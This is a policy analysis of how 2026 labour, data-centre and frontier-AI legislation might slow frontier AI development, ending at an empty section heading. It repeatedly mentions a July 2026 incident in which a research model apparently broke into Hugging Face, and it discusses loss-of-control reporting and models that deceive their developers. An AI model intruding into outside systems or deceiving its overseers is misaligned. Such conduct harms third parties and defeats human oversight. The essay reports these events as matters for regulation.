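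The money would come from ending a tax break for AI data centres called bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. With the break, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion that year at the 21% corporate tax rate. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, it would save $420 million in the first year and the rest later. The total deduction is the same, so ending the break would mainly delay the savings. At 8% interest, the delay would cost the company about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the servers.

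The increase is small, but it applies to compute, whether the servers are used to train models or to run them for customers. Warner's bill would therefore affect frontier development more directly than most labour policies do, even though it includes language against "taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". The change would lapse after five years.

The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds, would create a commission with ten voting members to study the problem. The commission would estimate how AI will change employment in each industry and have 13 months to recommend laws on retraining, unemployment insurance and taxation. It could subpoena documents, so Congress might learn more about how companies use AI, but the bill would not require any company to change how it uses AI.

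### Collective agreements

Unions can restrict automation without legislation. Under the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they receive was generated by AI. The union also reserved the right to argue that studios may not use writers' work to train models, the term that comes closest to affecting AI developers. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on port automation in 2025.

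Union contracts can be much stricter than a statute, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the young people whom employers aren't hiring have no contract to enforce. Unions have therefore also supported legislation. The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers both endorsed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

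### Taxes on AI

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*. Representative Greg Casar would instead tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the revenue would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

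Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal is far more drastic. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its equity. A public commission would vote those shares and choose directors. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the commission's members could try to stop decisions that might cause widespread job loss. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill seizes property and would also cover companies such as Tesla and Dell.

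| Policy | Whom it binds | Trigger | Where it acts | Sanction | Frontier model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley reports (not passed) | Public companies and federal agencies | The end of each quarter | Harm | Mainly publicity | No |
| California's SB 951 | Employers | A mass layoff that automation helped cause | Harm | Existing penalties for faulty notices | No |
| California's SB 947 | Employers | A decision to fire or discipline | Use | Action by state or local officials | No |
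| Warner's fund (not passed) | Data-centre owners, and employers that take grants | New equipment, or a grant | Inputs | Higher tax, or repayment of the grant | Slightly, through cost |
| Economy of the Future Commission (not passed) | Witnesses only | A subpoena | None | Enforcement of the subpoena | No |
| Collective agreements | Employers that sign | Use of AI in the work covered | Use | Arbitration or a strike | No |
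| Casar's and Kelly's taxes (not passed) | AI and technology companies | Tokens, or AI and advertising business | Mostly use | Tax | Slightly, through cost |
| Sanders's fund (not passed) | Companies with large AI receipts | $200 million a year | Every stage | Loss of half the equity | Possibly |

The two California laws in the table regulate companies as employers that use AI. They would apply to OpenAI just as they would to a supermarket, and they place no conditions on how OpenAI trains models or uses them internally. The federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

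### How a levy might affect training

Job-loss policies could still slow frontier development indirectly. If they made employers adopt AI more slowly, developers would earn less and have less to spend on training.

To estimate how large this effect might be, suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion pays a 5% levy, or $2 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, which was more than its revenue, so suppose, cautiously, that this developer also spends $40 billion a year on compute. If it can't raise its prices and takes the whole levy out of its compute budget, that budget falls by 5%.

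The levy would then cut the developer's compute by 5%. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, that would put the developer about 12 days behind. The levy is large compared with a single frontier training run, since $2 billion would pay for the computing in four runs at $500 million each. But a developer would be unlikely to cancel its most important run when it could cut something else, raise prices or borrow.

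A higher levy would have a larger effect. At 50%, it would halve the compute budget and put the developer about five months behind. Investors' reaction could also matter more than the levy itself. If the developer expected to keep 20% of its revenue as profit, a 5% levy would take a quarter of that profit. Investors might then value the company a quarter lower, so selling the same stake would raise a quarter less money. A tax on compute would discourage training more than a tax on revenue would, because the developer could reduce its tax by training less.

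Slower adoption alone might do very little to slow AI research. Developers base their spending on the revenue they expect in the future, so a year of weak sales affects it only if investors' expectations change. In the short run, slower adoption could even speed up research, because a developer with fewer customers to serve could use the spare chips for experiments.

### Whether compensation would make automation easier

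Compensation might have the opposite effect and speed up automation by removing a reason to resist it. Some people in the industry appear to see it that way. Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company to share the gains from AI with the public and ease political scrutiny. Sanders's bill also cites proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic for public wealth funds.

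Some legislators also argue for compensating workers instead of restricting AI. In March 2026 Warner proposed taxing data centres to pay for worker training. On the same day, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, and Warner called the moratorium "idiocy", according to Blasting News' *Warner propone una tassa sui data center per sostenere i lavoratori* (2026).

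One precedent comes from trade policy. In 1962 Congress created a programme to help workers who lost their jobs to imports, partly to win union support for lower tariffs. Unions supported the tariff cuts, but within about a decade they had turned against freer trade and dismissed the programme as inadequate. Compensation can apparently win support for a disruptive policy, but that support may not last.

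Sanders's fund could both help and hinder efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. He estimates that it would hold $7 trillion in shares and pay out 5% a year, or roughly $1,000 per person. If a long pause in training reduced the value of AI companies by a fifth, everyone's payment would eventually fall by about $200 a year, and some voters might oppose a pause for that reason. But the public would also gain votes in those companies.

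Payments from a transition fund wouldn't address complaints about fake images or children's safety, and no one has shown that they make people more willing to accept AI. They might, though, and that is a good reason not to count such a fund as a restraint on frontier development. But graduates who can't find a first job need help either way, so it isn't a good reason to oppose the fund.

### When the job is AI research

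Job loss and catastrophic risk overlap most clearly inside AI companies. If AI takes over the work of AI researchers, it replaces skilled employees, and the resulting faster research could lead to catastrophe. A labour rule might seem like a good way to catch this.

Most of these rules would not cover an AI developer that replaces its own researchers with AI. Under SB 951, a developer in California would have to disclose the replacement only if it laid off at least 50 people within a month. SB 947 would not apply, because an agent that designs experiments does not discipline workers. The Warner–Hawley reports would come closer, since they would include posts left unfilled because of AI. But as announced, the bill covers publicly traded companies, so a private developer would not have to report.

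Better drafting could close some of these gaps, but labour rules apply to changes in jobs, not to the speed of research, which is the source of the danger. A developer could have AI agents run ten times as many experiments as before while keeping all its researchers and hiring more. It would have no layoffs to report or displaced workers to retrain.

A token tax could cover automated AI research if it counted the tokens that a developer's own agents use, not just those it sells. The tax would make this research more expensive but not safer. A union of AI researchers could demand that a person approve what the agents do, but no frontier developer appears to have a union contract for its research staff.

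Sanders's bill is the only one of these proposals that would give outsiders a say in the decision to automate research. The bill would require the public directors to promote public safety as well as workers' welfare, even when this reduces profit. With half the votes, they could block a plan to automate research, but they couldn't impose a plan of their own without support from other shareholders. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competing companies. The commission could therefore restrain one developer at a time but couldn't arrange for all of them to slow down together, which competition makes difficult.

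Legislators have mostly treated job loss and catastrophic risk separately. Sen. Mark Warner announced his transition fund on the same day as a different bill that would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). Proposals to restrict AI systems that design more capable ones are also in separate bills.

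## Data-centre opposition and the supply of compute

Most complaints about AI have led to rules on products or on the people who use them. Opposition to data centres is the most likely exception, because residents who block them over bills, water, noise or land are blocking an input to frontier training. A developer can't keep training larger models without more computers, so a county board that rejects a data centre can restrict frontier AI even if it never discusses AI. Whether this slows any developer down depends on how much construction opponents stop and how easily the developer can get computing power elsewhere.

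### The evidence on bills and water

Good evidence supports the complaint about electricity bills. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a Cornell University study, published in *Nature Energy*, of four major American power grids between 2020 and 2025 and data on 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. The researchers found that data centres had pushed up the wholesale prices utilities pay for electricity, and that prices rose most on grids that were already stretched. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Some of campaigners' figures are weaker. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, report that the average Ohio energy bill rose 34% between 2022 and 2026, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of data centres from other causes of higher prices.

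A data centre can also hold bills down. The company Crusoe plans to build one in Callaway County, Missouri. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports that the head of the local electric cooperative expects rates to rise over the next decade either way, but by less with the data centre. He was speaking in favour of the project, but his claim is compatible with the Cornell study. A grid has large fixed costs, so a big new customer can reduce everyone else's share if the utility has capacity to spare. Bills go up if the utility has to build new power plants and lines and other customers help pay for them.

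The evidence on water is thinner. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that estimates of environmental effects vary widely because analysts can't see companies' data. Water use also depends heavily on the cooling system. A closed-loop system, which recirculates its water, can use up to 70% less than the cheaper alternative, according to a Callaway County commissioner cited in KBIA's *'The wild, wild west'* (2026). A complaint about water may therefore be well founded at one site but not another, and a developer can often address it by spending more on cooling.

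It is less clear how many opponents would be satisfied if a developer did. Most opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll agreed that electricity costs were a reason when the pollster suggested it. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Only 10% mentioned utility costs, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 13% a general distrust of AI or its industry. That people mentioned distrust about as often as utility costs gives some support to the view that opposition to data centres reflects a wider fear of AI.

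### The votes of November and December 2026

On 3 November, nearly every local ballot measure on data centres went against the industry, though counts of the measures differ. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses figures from CNBC and the election reference site Ballotpedia, which cover ten states. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reports that Redbud Consulting's own tracker counted 44 restrictive results.

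Slade and colleagues give 44 of 47, but theirs is the least reliable figure because they also write that all but one measure passed and that eight were still uncounted. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) explains that another total, 46 of 47, is Ballotpedia's count for the whole year up to 13 November. The trackers may also differ in what they include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts advisory questions and votes on agreements with developers as well as bans.

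In the small places that voted on these measures, Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for some restriction. Towns that hold such votes tend to be ones where residents have already organised, so national polls are a better guide to opinion elsewhere.

The measures varied widely. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts (MW) of power and five that banned all data centres. One of the five was Piqua, where Meta plans a site of up to 1,400 MW and where residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. A Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A developer could comply with the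 Kansas measure by choosing a different cooling system.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large projects. The measure would not have affected the data centre already being built there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*), but a councilman feared that the developer would respond to the measure by taking the site and its tax revenue out of the city (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

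Clarksville, Arkansas, was another exception. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that on 1 December voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and the vote covered only the financing. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on prohibiting data centres of 25 MW or more. *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (Bismarck Source, 2026) reports that more than 700 residents signed the petition for the Mandan vote, which responds to a $3.4 billion proposal by the developer Stark Power.

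The governors' races could matter more than all of these measures together. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, wants a moratorium that would end once legislators had regulated data centres' effects on property rights, air, water and power. Stanciuc says legislators could do this in the session that runs to mid-2027. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to a Reuters report summarised by Free Press Journal. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to impose restrictions hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

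In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has also called for a pause. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of the state's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. Power bills were the main issue in the commission's special elections a year earlier, so its new members have a clear reason to act on bills.

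### Projects cancelled or delayed

Opponents were blocking or delaying projects well before the elections. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first count by the research project Data Center Watch, covered two years. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figure for the second quarter of 2025 alone as 20 projects worth about $96 billion. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build outs worth $130 billion* gives the total in its title for the first four months of 2026.

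The first two totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, so a site that opens six months late counts the same as one that never opens. Opposition is often only one of several causes. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the data firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be delayed, partly because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment. Data-centre construction still reached a record in 2025.

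Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a much smaller figure. It reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts (GW), while companies expected to bring 38 GW online by 2027. The article doesn't say who compiled these figures, but they and the larger ones could both be right, because many towns ban data centres before anyone proposes one, and some developers give up before a ban. In Prosper, Texas, for example, a developer withdrew its proposal hours before the town council was due to discuss it. The 2.3 GW figure therefore probably understates what opponents have achieved, while the $130 billion figure probably overstates it.

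### Bans, pauses and ratepayer rules

A zoning ban prevents construction in one place while it is in force. Most bans are local, but the group Conserve Ohio wants to put a 25 MW limit on data centres into Ohio's constitution. Henry reports in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the proposal missed the 2026 ballot and that the group is now aiming for 2027.

E&E News' *Coming to a county near you* finds that most local moratoria are temporary pauses while officials write standards. They commonly last between six months and three years and do not affect existing data centres, according to the debate-briefing newsletter Debate Arguments. Denton, Texas, chose 90 days. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a developer still arranging land, power and finance might lose no time to a pause that short.

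In 2026, New York became the first state with a moratorium when an executive order paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature had voted earlier that year to stop permits until late 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. The governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so a similar bill may be more likely to become law in 2027.

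A pause on grid connections denies data centres electricity rather than land. The utility AEP Ohio refused new data-centre connections until July 2025. In Texas, Slade and colleagues report that Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections while the grid underwent an energy audit. Stanciuc reports that Abbott told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt permits. A pause across a whole grid is harder to avoid than a county's ban because developers can't get around it by moving to the next county.

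Ratepayer rules make data centres pay for the power and equipment they need. Rosado's *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (2026) says the federal Ratepayer Protection Act would have utilities secure money from developers before construction starts. Rosado recommends the bill as a way to keep building, which suggests it wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

The costs of delay suggest the same. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and it considers energy prices less important than speed. If a ratepayer rule added one cent per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site running at full power all year would pay about $8.8 million more. Ignoring interest, the rule would take 57 years to cost as much as the one-year delay. A developer would happily pay the extra if this persuaded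 a county to approve the site sooner. Two days after the elections, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres. Ratepayer rules may well be fair to households, but they could speed up construction.

In March, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. According to Brookings, their bill would pause AI data centres that draw more than 20 MW and use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, along with other facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation to ensure Americans' "safety and prosperity". It is the only one of these measures that makes the end of a pause depend on AI safety.

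The bill had gained little support by July, though Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium too. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for one, a small minority of the 535 voting members. President Trump strongly supports building data centres.

| Instrument | Example | What it stops | Likely effect on frontier compute |
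|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning ban | Granville, Ohio | Building in one place | Small, unless many good sites close |
| Moratorium | New York, up to a year | New permits | Small if short or local |
| Grid-connection pause | AEP Ohio, until July 2025 | New supply from the grid | Some delay, unless the site makes its own power |
| Ratepayer rule | Ratepayer Protection Act (not passed) | Nothing, if the developer pays | Slightly higher costs |
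| National moratorium | Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill (not passed) | Large AI sites across the country | Possibly large |

### How much delay a block would cause

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much local opposition has delayed any frontier model, but a simple calculation shows the rough scale. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Suppose total compute grows at the same rate, and opponents block 30% of one year's additions.

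Without the block, compute would grow from 1 to 3.3, an addition of 2.3. With it, only 70% of the addition arrives, so compute reaches 1 + 0.7 × 2.3 = 2.61. The delay is the time that normal growth would take to get from 2.61 to 3.3:

ln(3.3 ÷ 2.61) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months

Algorithms also improve, by a factor of two to six a year according to the estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite. If the factor is three, a developer's effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) normally grows by a factor of 3.3 × 3 = 9.9 a year. At that rate, the same gap closes in about 1.2 months.

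The growth rate of compute is uncertain, so the table also shows the result for a slower rate and for the fivefold growth of the largest training runs.

| Yearly growth in compute | Compute after a 30% block | Delay from compute alone | Delay if algorithms improve threefold | Same, but with all additions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.05 | 2.6 months | 1.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 3.3 times | 2.61 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 6.2 months |
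| 5 times | 3.80 | 2.0 months | 1.2 months | 7.1 months |

The 1.2-month delay hardly depends on how fast compute grows, and depends a little more on how fast algorithms improve. If compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the delay is 1.5 months if algorithms improve twofold and 0.9 months if they improve sixfold.

The known effect of local bans is far smaller than a 30% block. The three delayed developments are about 6% of the capacity due by 2027, and blocking 6% of a year's additions would cause a delay of about a week. In an extreme case, if the states in Goldman Sachs's estimate stopped all their planned capacity for a year and the United States had all the world's compute, the delay would be about two months.

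The calculation leaves out effects that could make the delay longer. It treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a block would also slow their work. It also omits investors' reactions. AI stocks fell sharply after the elections, and if financing became more expensive, developers might build less even where they were welcome.

Most importantly, it spreads the loss evenly across developers, whereas one blocked site could hurt one developer badly. Nexus Hubbard, a site under construction in Texas, has a planned capacity of 6.4 GW, mostly to serve Anthropic. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the start of 2026. A moratorium that covered sites under construction could therefore hurt Anthropic far more than the averages suggest, although most moratoria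 apply only to new projects.

Other omissions make the calculation overstate the effect of blocking a data centre. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to plan and build, which will slow growth even without opposition. A ban that stops a data centre for six months adds no delay if the chips or electrical transformers would have arrived six months late anyway. The calculation also assumes that the developer can't replace the blocked compute, which is often untrue.

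### Ways round a block

Developers' simplest response to opposition is to build elsewhere. Analysts told Reuters that projects might shift to other states, and even AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide to restricting data centres, acknowledges that developers may turn to neighbouring states with weaker rules. Moving would delay a project, but perhaps not by much. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer that lost a site early could have another running within about two years.

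Under a national moratorium, companies could not move their data centres to another state, but they could still build abroad. Debate Arguments' *Resolved* claims that most hyperscale (very large) data centres would relocate to other countries. That seems too confident, because few countries have enough spare power for many gigawatt sites, and Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build abroad. The briefing also predicts more small data centres, which is easier to believe. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW. A 24 MW site would be legal under the 25 MW limits in Ohio. A company would need about 42 such sites to match one gigawatt site, and spreading a single training run over that many is technically hard. But the company could serve customers from the small sites and keep its large ones for training.

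Developers can get round a pause on grid connections by installing their own gas turbines on site, but turbines bring noise and air pollution, and so more local opposition. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over xAI's turbines in Memphis. Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development* quotes Helen Kou, an analyst at BloombergNEF, as saying that delays from local opposition are cancelling out the time developers gain from such arrangements.

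A frontier developer can also get more compute without new data centres being built. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI compute probably belongs to or serves other organisations, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown. If opponents restricted that supply, the richest developers could outbid everyone else, and smaller companies and universities might run short first. Epoch AI expects it to become harder for the leading developers to outpace total supply within a few years, once they hold a much larger share of it. Limits on construction would then restrict them more directly.

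Finally, a developer can move compute from serving customers to training. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of compute, uses 40% for training and research and 60% for customers, and grows to 2.61 units in a year instead of the planned 3.3. It can still use the 1.32 units it had planned for training if it raises training's share from 40% to about 51%. That leaves 1.29 units for customers, a third less than planned but more than twice the 0.6 they had a year earlier. The company would lose some sales, but its most important training run would go ahead on schedule. This may be the biggest weakness of data-centre limits as a restraint on frontier models, because a company in a race would protect training first.

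### Whether slower construction makes AI safer

Some people who worry about catastrophe support moratoria on data centres because frontier training depends on large ones. Delay gives researchers more time to find ways of controlling models and legislators more time to write rules. But a delay of a month or so is little help to a Congress that took 17 months to respond to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A complete national halt lasting three years would delay the frontier by about 19 months, on the same assumptions as before, but nothing close to such a halt has passed.

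Brookings notes that many in Congress oppose any slowdown because they fear losing ground to China. It also objects that moratoria will achieve little unless officials use the time to gather data and write lasting rules. This objection applies as much to catastrophic risk as to local water supplies. A model that arrives six months late, with the same weak security and lack of testing, is about as dangerous as it would have been on time. A moratorium also does nothing about existing models, including those that broke into Hugging Face. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill at least partly answers Brookings's objection by ending the pause only when Congress legislates, although "comprehensive AI legislation" could contain nothing about frontier training.

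A pause might make later progress more abrupt. If construction stopped for a year while companies kept preparing sites, storing chips and improving algorithms, they could build two years' worth of capacity in the year after the pause ended. At the growth rate used above, compute would grow almost elevenfold that year instead of 3.3-fold. Developers would have less time to learn from each new model before training a much larger one, and safety researchers would have less warning.

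This is a serious argument against a short national halt, but it depends on the industry catching up quickly. Developers already struggle to get enough power and grid equipment, and they would all need the same electricians and transformers when the pause ended. The argument is much weaker against scattered local bans, since most of the blocked compute would probably be built elsewhere in the meantime.

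Safety campaigners also disagree about whether to ally with people who oppose data centres for other reasons. Someone who fears loss of control could gain many allies by talking about water use. But if the claims about water turned out to be exaggerated, opponents could use them to dismiss every warning about AI, including better-founded ones. The alliance could also end as soon as a company installed closed-loop cooling and paid its own power bill, although many opponents of data centres distrust the technology itself and may stay. Safety campaigners would probably do best to support protections for water and electricity bills where the evidence is good, and to make their own case separately.

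The best argument for local vetoes may be that they give the public bargaining power. Microsoft has promised to cover its electricity costs and replenish more water than it uses. CoreWeave signed a binding 20-year agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that caps its water intake. Google is paying Cedar Rapids, Iowa, $400,000 a year for 15 years to compensate for noise and land use.

A local government that cannot block a data centre can still win concessions. Callaway County has no zoning rules that could stop Crusoe, but it could offer a tax cut. In return, Crusoe agreed to closed-loop cooling and about $20 million of community projects, including a new emergency call centre. Jessica Slisz, a local organiser who had not wanted the data centre, called the agreement "our way to kind of stick our finger in there".

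Residents can struggle to tell whether they got a good deal. A Callaway commissioner said the data centre would bring in more than $100 million in taxes every year, while a Crusoe director put the agreement's total at almost $100 million over 25 years. Developers also know far more than counties do about what a site is worth to them. Carnegie estimates that avoiding a year's delay at a 100 MW site is worth more than 80 times what Google will pay Cedar Rapids in total, so communities could probably ask for much more than they have.

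So far they have asked for money, quiet and water. None of these agreements sets terms for the models inside the building. A state could in principle attach safety conditions to a permit, but a county would be badly placed to do so. It has no staff who could judge whether a developer had tested a model properly, and the tests would often happen in another state. A developer that objected to the conditions could also build in a county without them, and the first county would lose the tax revenue.

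## Laws aimed at frontier development

A few laws regulate frontier models directly, rather than through rules on buildings, products or jobs. California and New York have each enacted one, Illinois legislators passed a third in spring 2026, and the European Union has its own rules. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though some members have proposed measures that go much further.

### What the enacted laws require

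Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model they release and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

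SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and no official can use it to block a model. A developer that promised not to release a dangerous model would break the law by releasing it, but the developer writes the promise itself and can weaken it later if it publishes its reasons. The penalty is only about 0.2% of the computing cost of a frontier training run.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it, unless it fell into a separate category for models that deceive their developer. This may be one reason California's lawsuit relies on older, general laws.

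New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can face a $3 million penalty for a repeat violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of developers' claims.

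The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

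The EU rules are therefore the only ones in force that let an official take a frontier model off the market. But such an order would apply only in Europe, and the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on sale. It probably wouldn't have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring date it to June, when the two released a broader discussion draft.

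The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a model, and must report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly audit and report regularly on the risks of internal use. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate, including those for internal use.

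The bill closes the gap in California's incident rule by covering any loss of control, even if it injures no one. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July 2026, so it would probably have had to report the intrusion by about 22 July. The public might not have learned of it any sooner, since the reports are confidential.

Under the bill's unusual standard for adequate precautions, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. For example, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of killing a million people would pass, because its expected harm is $130 billion at $13 million per life, roughly the value that federal agencies use. With the same benefits, a model with a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing human extinction would fail. The result would depend almost entirely on whether the assessor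 thought extinction was a real possibility, which experts dispute.

Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so unless Congress amended the bill, it would fail to cover a growing number of dangerous models as algorithms improved.

The strongest part of the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would work as follows:

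1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger is too urgent. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order.
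4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

Courts generally couldn't suspend a provisional order, though a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, so 50 days of violations could cost as much as the computing for a frontier training run. Deliberate violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

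An order could have covered both the research model in July and the model in training in September. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The July intrusion caused far less harm than that, so the secretary would have needed evidence that worse was about to happen.

The commerce secretary also wouldn't have to use the power, and serves a president who opposes restraints on AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the secretary refused to act, the federal government could have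 less power to stop a model than it might claim under other laws.

The July text would also block state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The July text would leave alone state laws that protect children, regulate companies that use AI or apply to businesses generally, so most state laws that address public grievances would survive.

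On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that replaces this with floor preemption, under which federal law overrides only weaker state laws. States could keep stricter audit requirements or ban the release of dangerous models. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would address the acceleration of AI research more directly than any enacted American law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him.

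### Bans, shutdown powers and a voluntary accord

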